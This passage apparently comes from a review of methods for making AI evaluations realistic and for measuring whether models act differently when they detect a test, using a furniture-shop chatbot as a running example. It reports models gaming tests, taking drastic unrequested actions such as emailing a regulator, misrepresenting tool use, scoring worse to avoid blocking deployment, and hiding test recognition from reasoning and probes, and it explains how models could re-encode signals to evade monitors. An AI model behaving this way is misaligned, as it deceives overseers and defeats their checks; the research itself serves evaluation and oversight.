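On average, deception fell by about 25 percentage points, while honesty and refusals each rose by about 13. These figures need some caution because an older abstract of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports changes only about half as large, with deception down 12.40%, honesty up 5.26% and refusals up 6.38%, for the same 371 prompts and the same 30% rise in probe score. The newer abstract also reports that deception fell most for Claude Opus 4.1, although the results show larger falls for Llama and Gemini.

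Xiong and colleagues found that models looked more deceptive on the original tests than on the rewritten ones. This is evidence against their conclusion that benchmark scores are optimistic upper bounds on a model's honesty.

A more basic problem is that the rewriting seems to have changed the task. In the original missed-deadline prompt, the model speaks as the employee, and Claude invented a technical problem as an excuse. In the selected rewrite, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude advised owning up. The first answer follows an instruction to play a dishonest character, while the second gives advice to someone who may be about to lie. A model could give both answers without being inconsistent or suspecting a test. The change isn't limited to this prompt, because the instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet call for a question from the narrator, such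 as "what should I say when ...?"

Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand for unchanged intent, but the employee's intent can stay the same while the model's role changes. They also found that prompts with larger gains in probe score more often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one or a refusal. Realism could explain this, or the probe may give higher scores to prompts that have moved further from role-play. A better control would compare the highest- and lowest-scoring of the seven rewrites. If all seven ask for advice, the model's role stays the same, and a remaining difference in behaviour is more likely to come from realism.

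Probes of this kind may also respond to the layout typical of benchmarks, according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which separates a prompt's layout from its context. The paper tested only linear probes on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. If the finding extends to Xiong and colleagues' probe, removing a "question:" label could raise a prompt's score without making the situation more believable.

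The shop could make the same mistake. If a rewriting model turned "I want my money back for this sofa" into "how do people usually get a refund on a sofa?", the message might sound natural, but it would no longer pressure the chatbot to promise a refund.

### Searching among drafts during the test

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues use a method called critique refinement to make each of the auditor's actions more realistic before the tested model sees it. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result. A separate copy of the tested model reads the conversation with the draft added and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic of the two versions.

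In the main setting, four drafts each go through two rounds of criticism and revision, and the best version of each enters a knockout contest. If every draft, critique, revision and comparison takes one model call, a single action takes 31 calls. Only the final winner enters the conversation.

The copies of the tested model act as a domain classifier that the auditor tries to fool. No model's weights change, so all of the improvement comes from search, which starts over with each new action.

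Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 test scenarios on each of four models. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore still identified the test in more than nine comparisons out of ten. The models also mentioned less often that they were being tested, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before.

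Repeated criticism accounts for most of the gain. On a subset of 50 scenarios with Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of criticism on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely helped. With a critique, the auditor can remove a specific flaw, whereas another draft from the same auditor tends to have the same flaws.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether longer audits would be a better use of the computing power. They let an ordinary auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30, with several attempts at the same scenario, using roughly as much computing power as critique refinement. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. But the most worrying attempt revealed more misbehaviour than critique refinement. An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures may therefore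 do better with more attempts, as long as the tested model isn't adjusting its behaviour to tests.

Kissane and colleagues had tried a simpler search, in which the auditor went back and rewrote its last message whenever the tested model voiced suspicion. The model voiced suspicion less often in the final conversations, but they gave up on the approach. This kind of search misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

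### Running agents in their real software

Coding agents normally work inside a harness, the software that supplies their instructions and tools and passes their commands to a computer. Petri's auditor usually imitates one. DISH, the second method from Ahlqvist and colleagues, runs the tested model inside a real harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. It intercepts traffic between the harness and the model so the auditor still controls what the model sees.

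On 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions, the real harness raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The win rates for the other three models rose by only one or two points, which was not statistically significant. Adding critique refinement gave the highest win rate for all five models, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The harness alone hardly changed how often models mentioned being tested.

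Much of the remaining unrealism does not come from strange tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had Petri simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original session. Although both versions had the same task, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated files, tool results and later user messages must still have shown that it was a test.

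### Why realism and a test's purpose pull apart

Critique refinement also made the auditor stray from what the test was meant to measure. Ahlqvist and colleagues had language-model judges score, from 0 to 1, how closely each audit followed its instructions. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. It fell less for the other three models, but no version of the method avoided the loss entirely.

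The reason is that a test's content can give it away as much as its wording. Let $c$ be what a message asks for and $s$ how the customer phrases it. For a judge that sees equal numbers of test and real messages, the odds that a message is real are

$$\frac{P_{\text{real}}(c)}{P_{\text{synthetic}}(c)} \times \frac{P_{\text{real}}(s \mid c)}{P_{\text{synthetic}}(s \mid c)} .$$

Requests for a neighbour's address are 5,000 times as common in the shop's test set as in real conversations, so the first factor is 1/5,000. If the staff phrased these requests exactly as customers do, the second factor would be 1 but the first would not change, so an ideal judge would still give each request only a 0.02% chance of being real.

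An auditor seeking a higher score therefore soon has to change the message's content. The auditor might start with "What number do the Hendersons live at?" and revise it to "You left my parcel with a neighbour, which house?" The second message is more believable and still tests whether the chatbot reveals an address. Another revision could produce "Where's my parcel?", which would fool the judge more often but no longer test this.

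How quickly this happens depends on the critic. In ten scenarios prone to drift, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The audits returned to their purpose only when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific goal of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to help with high-stakes scenarios, which probably made the audits less realistic but kept more of them focused on their purpose.

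When Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the audit followed its instructions about as closely as before, the win rate still improved for all four models, so the gains in realism did not come only from abandoning the tests.

However, a change in measured behaviour is hard to interpret when the test has changed too. Under critique refinement, a general score for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5, but the audits had also become less blunt, more gradual and longer. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic audits no longer combined those conditions, but Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that arrived as part of routine work. Neither change shows that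 a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a similar result from Gram, a system for auditing Google's Gemini agents. Making the environments more realistic and reducing nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost zero. The earlier tests may have overestimated the risk, but the nudges were part of what those tests measured, so the result does not show the effect of realism alone.

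The shop could reduce the problem by comparing its address requests only with real messages that also ask for personal details, which brings the first factor closer to 1. It could also reject any draft that no longer asks for the address before judging how realistic the rest are. A generator trained against a domain classifier needs the same protection.

### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator with enough real conversations may not need synthetic messages. In Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues take a random user message from a recent ChatGPT conversation, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the older model's reply. The new model writes its own reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after the new model's release. The same grading model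 later checks real replies to see whether the forecast was right.

The method was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where a rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 (92%), compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts evaluations. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, it was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts evaluations were right in 16.

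Predicting the rates themselves was harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

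Overall, Deployment Simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change will do badly on large changes, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

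To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real traffic again. Its rates of misbehaviour should have stayed the same, but some changed, so the simulation must have differed from the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore contributed less to the errors than the differences between the simulation and the real service.

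Replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for each group of traditional evaluations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations. A new model would continue from an older model's replies, and might recognise the simulation from the difference in style.

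A domain classifier trained on real and simulated conversations might find differences that GPT-5.2 missed, so similar percentages do not prove that the conversations cannot be told apart.

### Replay with tools and public data

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the results of tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

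The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared one real and one simulated continuation of each session. The simulated version won 49.5% of the comparisons, up from 11.6% without this material.

The experiment included a form of adversarial optimisation. Over eight rounds, automated agents alternately improved the simulator's instructions and the judge's. The weights stayed fixed, but the process was much like training a generator against a domain classifier. Because the simulator had adapted to this kind of judge, a new classifier might still separate real from simulated sessions.

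Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases. This is encouraging for OpenAI's models, but WildChat's users talked to older ChatGPT models, so their conversations may be less informative about other companies' products.

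### How rare a failure replay can measure

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit of 700,000 conversations to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A behaviour that should occur 20 times on average meets this condition:

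$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 occurrences}] \approx \sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{-20}\,\frac{20^k}{k!} \approx 0.005 .$$

The threshold for OpenAI's audit of real traffic after GPT-5.4's release is twenty occurrences in 700,000 conversations, a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. By the same rule, a simulation based on 200,000 conversations, roughly the number OpenAI had from GPT-5.2, could reliably find only behaviours that occur at least once in 10,000 replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages at all. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average.

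Even the larger audit might miss a chatbot that reveals a neighbour's address every time someone asks for it. If one conversation in 100,000 includes such a request, only about seven would turn up in 700,000 conversations. A small shop with 5,000 conversations to replay could reliably discover only failures that affect at least 0.4% of replies.

Replay also stops after one reply, because the customer's next message was a response to the old chatbot. If the new chatbot offers a voucher where the old one apologised, the shop has no record of what the customer would have said. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns in early experiments, but finding failures that develop over several messages still requires a person or model to play the customer.

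### Data, cost and reach

None of these studies compares its method with an adversarially trained generator, so any ranking must be based on what each method requires and where it can be used.

| Method | Real data needed | Main cost | Use beyond past traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real material for the simulator | System prompts, tool definitions, code | Collecting suitable material | Yes, but strange scenarios still look like tests |
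| Rewriting with a probe | Examples of test and real prompts to train the probe | Several rewrites per prompt, access to a model's internals | Yes, but the task may change |
| Search among drafts | None for the search itself | About 31 model calls per action | Yes, with some loss of the test's purpose |
| Replay | Many recent conversations | Building the simulation, then one reply and its grading per conversation | Very little |
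| Adversarially trained generator | Enough real inputs to train and check domain classifiers | Repeated training of generator and classifier | Only if the evaluator fixes the unusual content |

A company with plenty of recent traffic has little reason to train a generator to forecast common failures. The generator's messages would at best be as realistic as the ones the company already has. The largest errors in replay came from the simulated environment, and better user messages would not fix those errors.

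A trained generator is more useful as a simulated customer who reacts to the new chatbot's replies. It could also take less compute than search in the long run. A test with 30 auditor actions takes about 930 model calls with critique refinement, whereas a trained generator needs one call per action after training. That saving matters only if someone runs many tests and the generator doesn't need retraining for each new product or tested model.

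Before the chatbot's first release, the shop has no conversations to replay or to use for adversarial training. It could still run its tests with the chatbot's real instructions, return policy and order system. Once customers start using the chatbot, the shop can replay their conversations to measure how often the chatbot makes forbidden promises, while staff continue to write the address requests. A trained generator becomes worth considering if the simulated customers in longer conversations are still easy to tell from real ones.

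## Training the tested model not to register the difference

The furniture shop's address requests stand out from ordinary traffic even when worded realistically, because customers rarely make such requests. The shop could instead leave these messages as they are and train the chatbot until its features no longer show whether a message comes from a test. Santos-Grueiro attempts this with regime-blind fine-tuning, where "regime" means the model's situation, either evaluation or deployment.

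Santos-Grueiro borrows gradient reversal from domain adaptation, where Ganin and colleagues used it to match features so that a network would predict labels better in a new domain. Santos-Grueiro instead matches features to remove information that a model could use to behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

### The objective and the two phases

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers called blocks. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the last block's output at the current position. Santos-Grueiro attaches a probe at this point, a two-layer network with 512 hidden units that tries to predict the regime. Let $z$ be the prompt, $r$ its regime, $y$ the answer in the training data and $h_\theta(z)$ the last block's output. The model $\pi_\theta$ and the probe $d_\psi$ then train on

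$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L_{\text{task}}(\pi_\theta(z), y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{probe}}(d_\psi(h_\theta(z)), r) \right].$$

Gradient reversal works as before, with the probe as the domain classifier and the task loss preserving the model's ability to answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the model to make the regime hard to predict. Santos-Grueiro chose the last block because applying the same pressure to earlier blocks might damage the model's general language ability.

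In the first phase, $\lambda$ rises steadily from zero over 80 training steps. At intervals, Santos-Grueiro records the probe's accuracy, the task loss, how often the model misbehaves and whether it can still do the task. This shows roughly where behaviour changes, but $\lambda$ and training time rise together, so either could be the cause.

The second phase therefore starts again from the original model and keeps $\lambda$ fixed at the lower edge, middle or upper edge of the range where behaviour changed. A comparison model receives the same training without the probe. The two phases use different settings for the adapters, the small added matrices that are the only part of the model that training changes. Under the usual convention, these settings make the adapters' contribution four times smaller in the second phase, so the same $\lambda$ may not have the same effect in both phases.

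### Six experiments on two small models

Santos-Grueiro tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. All three case studies use a cue in the prompt as a substitute for real test and deployment regimes.

In the sycophancy case, the prompt describes the user as a scientist or a flat-earther and asks for the shape of the Earth. The answer in the training data is "sphere" for the scientist and "flat" for the flat-earther. In the second case, the prompt gives a year and asks for a database query. The query for 2025 is harmless, but the one for 2026 also deletes the users table. In the third case, a debug marker in the prompt is supposed to make the model reveal a memorised secret.

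| Case | Fixed pressure, Qwen | Result in the paper's summary table | Fixed pressure, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | Agreement gone, probe at chance | 0.80 |
| Date trigger | 0.75 | Harmful command gone, probe still above chance | 0.75 |
| Data leakage | 0.50 | Leak gone, probe at chance | 0.50 |

The pressures in the summary table match those for Qwen. In every case, the comparison model kept the bad behaviour, and the paper reports no loss of ability.

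Other parts of the paper are less favourable. In the date-trigger test on Qwen, rising pressure had no clear effect, which conflicts with the summary table. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of sycophancy on Qwen. In one, the sycophantic agreement disappears and the probe fails at the same pressure, about 0.06. In the other, a figure caption, the probe fails at about 0.5 but the agreement continues until about 1.0. If the caption is right, 0.06 was below the range where behaviour changed.

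The Llama runs repeated all three cases, with mixed results. Across the two models, Santos-Grueiro describes some runs in which the bad behaviour disappeared although the probe could still identify the regime, and others in which it disappeared but returned under stronger pressure. For sycophancy, the fixed pressure on Llama was more than 13 times that on Qwen, so a setting that works on one model can't be assumed to work on another.

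### Fixed prompts and word searches

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint with very simple measurements. For sycophancy, the model answers one fixed prompt from the flat-earther and always chooses the most probable next token. Repeating the test gives the same answer, so the measured rate of agreement can only be 0% or 100%.

The abrupt changes may come from a near tie between the two answers. Half of the training answers are "sphere" and half are "flat", so if the model cannot distinguish the two users, the task loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability of 50%. A shift from 50.1% to 49.9% for "flat" would then look like a fall in sycophancy from 100% to 0%. Bad behaviour could also return under stronger pressure because the probabilities shifted slightly the other way, even if the model had not found a new way to represent the regime.

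The flat-earther prompt alone cannot measure the behavioural gap either. Removing the difference between regimes does not favour the better behaviour, so a model that told both scientists and flat-earthers that the Earth is flat would be completely regime-blind and still score 100% for sycophancy.

An answer counts as bad if a simple word search finds certain strings in it. The search for flat-earth answers looks for "flat", "plane" or "ice wall", so it would count "The Earth is not flat" and also "The Earth is a round planet", since "planet" contains "plane". For the date trigger, any answer containing "table" counts as harmful, even if it deletes nothing.

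The measure of ability also has problems. For sycophancy, the paper's appendix describes measuring ability by searching the same answer for words such as "round" and "globe". An answer that says only that the Earth is flat should score 0%, but the main text reports that ability stayed at 100% throughout. For data leakage, the appendix defines ability as not revealing the secret, so a model that always reveals it must score 0%. The summary table nevertheless lists the comparison model as having both full leakage and preserved ability. The printed training examples for data leakage contain only harmless answers and never mention the secret, so they do not explain how the model memorised it.

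The probe's accuracy is just as coarse for sycophancy, where the training data consist of two sentences, each repeated 60 times. Apart from random noise during training, a probe gives each sentence one label, so it is right 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. If it assigned the flat-earther regime a probability of 51% for one sentence and 52% for the other, its accuracy would be 50% even though its scores would separate the two perfectly.

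These experiments show that gradient reversal can change a model's response to a known cue. To find out whether gradient reversal also reduces the model's response to being tested, the shop would need varied test and customer messages, several sampled replies to each, and new classifiers trained after fine-tuning.

### The information bound

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between regimes. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss from a reply, and let $I$ be the mutual information between the conversation and its regime, which measures how much the conversation reveals about the regime. When tests and deployment are equally common, $I$ runs from 0, if the conversation reveals nothing, to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, if it always reveals the regime. The bound is

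$$\text{behavioural gap} \le B\sqrt{2I}.$$

The proof assumes that the regime can affect a reply only through the conversation, so the reply carries no more information about the regime than the conversation does. If that information is $I$, the total variation distance between replies in tests and in deployment is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. For a loss between 0 and $B$, the average loss in tests and in deployment can differ by at most $B$ times this distance.

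Suppose the shop counts a forbidden refund promise as a loss of 1 and any other reply as 0, so $B = 1$. If the only difference between the domains is that 55% of staff messages and 45% of customer messages contain an order number, then

$$I = \ln 2 + 0.55\ln 0.55 + 0.45\ln 0.45 \approx 0.0050,$$

and the gap is at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0050} = 0.10$. If the chatbot made forbidden promises in 2% of tests, it would make them in at most 12% of customer conversations. That is informative, though still too loose for a decision about refunds.

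If every staff message contains an order number and no customer message does, $I$ is 0.693 and the limit is 118 percentage points. Two rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so this limit rules nothing out. The same is true whenever $I$ is at least 0.5, which must be the case if a classifier can identify the regime more than about 95% of the time.

The bound is also vacuous for Santos-Grueiro's own prompts, because each one states its regime, and fine-tuning the model leaves the prompts unchanged. Applying the bound to the fine-tuning would require replacing the conversation with the model's features. This works for the next token, which depends only on the last block's output. But a whole reply depends on features at every step, so limiting the regime information in the features at the end of the prompt does not limit it for the rest of the reply.

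The formula also holds only if $I$ is calculated with tests and deployment weighted equally. If only 1% of conversations are tests, $I$ cannot exceed 0.056, even if every conversation reveals whether it is a test. The formula would then limit the gap to 33 points, although a chatbot that behaved perfectly in every test and failed every customer would have a gap of 100 points. Santos-Grueiro notes in an appendix that unequal shares change the constant in the formula.

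A more serious problem is that Santos-Grueiro allows the loss to depend on the regime. Suppose a chatbot makes a forbidden promise in every conversation, and each promise costs the shop £300 when a customer receives it but nothing in a test. If the messages are also identical in both regimes, $I$ is 0 and the formula gives a gap of 0, but the true gap in average loss is £300. Santos-Grueiro claims in the appendix that the proof does not assume equal losses, but the proof uses one loss function for both regimes. The bound therefore holds only for a loss that depends on the reply alone, such as whether it contains a forbidden promise.

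Even with a suitable loss, a failed probe does not show that $I$ is small. In Elazar and Goldberg's work, a newly trained classifier reached 59.7% accuracy after the adversarial classifier had fallen to chance. If the two regimes are equally common, that accuracy implies that $I$ is at least 0.019, before allowing for sampling error. At that value, the formula would permit a gap of 19 points.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that developers publish an "invariance certificate" reporting how well a named class of probes can predict the regime from a named layer. The shop could treat successful probes as a warning, but Santos-Grueiro does not recommend using the certificate alone to decide whether to release a model.

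### Hiding the signal from the probe

Gradient reversal rewards any change that increases the probe's error, including changes that preserve the information. Suppose the probe has learnt that a high value of one feature indicates a test. The model could swap the values, giving tests a low value and deployment inputs a high one. The probe would be wrong every time, but the feature would separate tests from deployment as clearly as before. The model could also spread the signal over combinations of features that the probe is too simple to detect.

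If the chatbot's next token depends on the regime, the last block's output must differ, and a probe that finds no difference there has missed it. But both replies could begin "Thanks for getting in touch", with the regime affecting only the later sentence about the refund. The chatbot could retrieve the signal from earlier layers when it reaches that sentence, so a probe at the end of the prompt might find nothing even if it could read every feature at that point.

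Santos-Grueiro accepts that a model may re-encode the regime, and describes the method as making regime-dependent behaviour more difficult without guaranteeing its removal. Santos-Grueiro argues that training tends to use simple, easily decoded features. If these are no longer available, the model has to use more complex ones, which are less stable and use capacity that the task also needs.

This is plausible for behaviour that a model picked up by accident. But the experiments don't measure how difficult re-encoding is, and in some of them the bad behaviour returned as the pressure rose. If re-encoding caused that return, it wasn't too difficult for the model. It might be harder for a model with many tasks to learn than for an adapter trained on two sentences, or easier because a larger model has more spare capacity.

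OpenAI raises a similar concern about training against metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. Training against probes or the model's written reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection. A developer would need a trusted way to tell whether the reasoning had stopped or only become harder to detect. OpenAI is therefore testing new detection methods on cases where models still state this reasoning.

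Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues built a model that shows how existing detectors can fail. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they think they are being tested. The researchers then trained Qwen not to mention testing or the sign in its reasoning, while still adding the sign to its final answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the original model called the prompt a test question in 43% of its reasoning traces. The altered model did so in 20% but added the sign to 99.9% of its answers.

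Donnelly and colleagues then tried to use the model's features to predict the sign before it appeared. They used linear probes and two other interpretability methods, all built on the original model so that none could have learnt what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and none did reliably better than chance on every set. A probe trained directly on the sign might do better, but an evaluator testing an ordinary model would have no such label.

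This result shows that a model can stop stating a distinction but still act on it, even when several probes fail to detect the distinction. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained for that combination, so the result does not show that regime-blind fine-tuning makes models hide what they recognise.

### Results that apply only to the altered model

Suppose the original chatbot makes forbidden promises in 1% of tests and 6% of customer conversations, entirely because it recognises tests. Perfect regime-blind training would make the two rates equal. That rate could be 1%, 6% or something else, depending on the training data and on what the model does by default when it cannot identify the regime. Testing the altered chatbot would therefore not reveal the original's 6% rate. The shop would also have to repeat the training and checks after each major update.

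The training could also remove information the chatbot needs. If all the test messages date from March and all the customer messages from June, the date identifies the regime. Training the chatbot to hide the regime would then discourage it from using the date, which it needs to decide whether a sofa is still within its return period. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that tasks which legitimately depend on deployment conditions may suffer. The shop could reduce the problem by varying the dates in both sets before training.

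Santos-Grueiro also argues that the method could protect against unidentified triggers, provided they work by signalling deployment. The experiments do not test this claim, because in each one the regime labels mark the exact cue that controls the behaviour. A fairer test would train on one set of cues and check whether a different trigger had lost its effect.

### Steering the model during a test

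Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, an evaluator adds a fixed direction to its features, such as one that distinguishes real users from evaluators. The evaluator can limit steering to the test, so the shop could still release the original chatbot. But the test predicts the original chatbot's behaviour only if steering puts the chatbot in the same state as a real conversation would.

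Donnelly and colleagues compared steering against plain instructions on the model that adds a section sign. The table gives the share of answers containing the sign on exam questions (MMLU), TruthfulQA, harmful requests (HarmBench) and real chats (WildChat).

| Intervention | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.9% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Instructions say the model is deployed | 98.3% | 97.9% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
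| Instructions say this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Features steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 79.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon but left it on most answers to exam-style questions. The instruction that said there was no evaluation worked much better than the one that mentioned deployment, perhaps because someone can also evaluate a deployed model. But the model had learnt a rule linking the sign to evaluations, so it may have just applied that rule to what the instruction said. An ordinary model might not believe the instruction.

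A direction can influence a model's behaviour even when a probe using it fails to predict that behaviour. On WildChat, the steering direction predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.48 when measured just before the model's reasoning, slightly worse than guessing. Steering along it still reduced the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 0.9%, and steering in the opposite direction raised it to 37.5%.

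Experiments on ordinary open models support the same conclusion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes separated test prompts from real chats in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probes poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. In most of the models, their correlation with such mentions was no stronger than a random direction's.

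Steering four of these models towards evaluation made them mention evaluation more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering towards deployment did not consistently reduce such mentions, partly because they were already rare. Very strong steering at some layers caused one model, Qwen3-32B, to return empty replies.

Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to recognising tests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models and found widespread side effects. These were often asymmetric, so steering one behaviour could strengthen a second while steering the second weakened the first.

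Awareness of tests may be connected to sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of evaluation. Steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. The steering experiment did not test whether the connection also works in reverse. If it does, making the shop's chatbot less aware of tests might also make it less eager to please, and it would then promise fewer refunds for a reason unrelated to the test.

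The shop could check for side effects by replaying real customer messages with and without steering. If steering towards deployment raised the rate of forbidden promises on these messages from 4% to 7%, it would probably be doing more than stopping the chatbot from recognising tests. The check is imperfect because some real messages also look like tests to the chatbot, and steering should change its responses to those even if it has no side effects.

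### Ordinary training against misbehaviour

Ordinary alignment training may not be enough to make a model behave well whether or not it suspects a test. OpenAI's figures for o3 show uneven changes between the end of a stage of capability training and release. In a test that gives the model an impossible coding task, the share of samples with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another, where the model learns that a high score would prevent its deployment, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

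OpenAI suggests that a model can pass alignment training by revising its guess about what the test rewards, without adopting the intended reasons for behaving well. Training data can also teach models about tests. Donnelly and colleagues describe work by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had learnt how evaluations are designed could score as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. Filtering out material about evaluation design would remove one source of this knowledge, but the model could still recognise the shop's tidy messages from their wording.

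## Behavioural differences that an inseparable test set still hides

Even if none of the furniture shop's classifiers can distinguish its improved test messages from customers' messages, the chatbot may still fail at a different rate in tests than in deployment. The maximum difference depends on what the classifiers could detect and what the shop gave them to compare.

### The behaviour as a domain classifier

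The chatbot's behaviour divides messages into those that lead to a forbidden promise and those that don't. The shop can use this division as a domain classifier by labelling a message "real" whenever the chatbot makes a forbidden promise. Let $p_{\text{synthetic}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ be the failure rates in the two domains. With equal numbers of synthetic and real messages,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12\, p_{\text{real}} + \tfrac12\left(1 - p_{\text{synthetic}}\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{synthetic}}\right).$$

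If failures are more common in the tests, the shop can swap the two labels. A behavioural gap of size $\Delta$ therefore yields a classifier with an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta$. The best possible classifier is at least as accurate, and its accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, so

$$\Delta \le \mathrm{TV}.$$

Suppose the chatbot fails on 1% of test messages and 5% of customers' messages. In an equal mix of the two, guessing a message's source from whether the chatbot failed would be right 52% of the time. If no classifier could tell the two sources apart with more than 51% accuracy, the gap in failure rates would have to be smaller.

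The argument also works if the chatbot answers the same message differently each time. Let $f(x)$ again be the probability that it fails on message $x$. The gap equals the difference between the two domains in how often $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. At least one threshold must give a difference as large as the average, and classifying messages by whether $f(x)$ exceeds that threshold achieves the required accuracy.

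This bound covers every behaviour that depends only on the message, including ones nobody has thought to measure. If the shop cares only about forbidden promises and can run the chatbot on customers' messages, counting those promises is more direct than using the bound.

The shop's own classifiers may fall short of the best possible accuracy. A classifier can detect the gap only if it can represent a rule close to the one that triggers the behaviour and has seen enough examples to learn that rule. For example, a classifier that only counts words cannot learn a trigger that depends on word order. Even if a classifier has learnt the right rule, the shop needs about 3,900 held-out messages for an 80% chance of distinguishing 52% accuracy from guessing.

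### A tested model that detects more than the classifier

Suppose the shop's real order numbers end in a check digit, calculated from the other digits, and the staff made up the test numbers at random. Nine out of ten made-up numbers fail the check. If every message contains an order number, a classifier that can do the calculation is right 95% of the time, while one that treats the digits as meaningless text stays at 50%. A chatbot that can do the calculation could behave differently on 90% of the test messages, even though the weaker classifier can't tell them from real ones.

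A language-model judge's ability strongly affects how realistic it finds a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had three Claude models each compare audits of themselves with real transcripts. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, judged the ordinary audits more realistic in 66% of comparisons, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. An evaluator who relied on Haiku would have concluded that the tests were already realistic enough.

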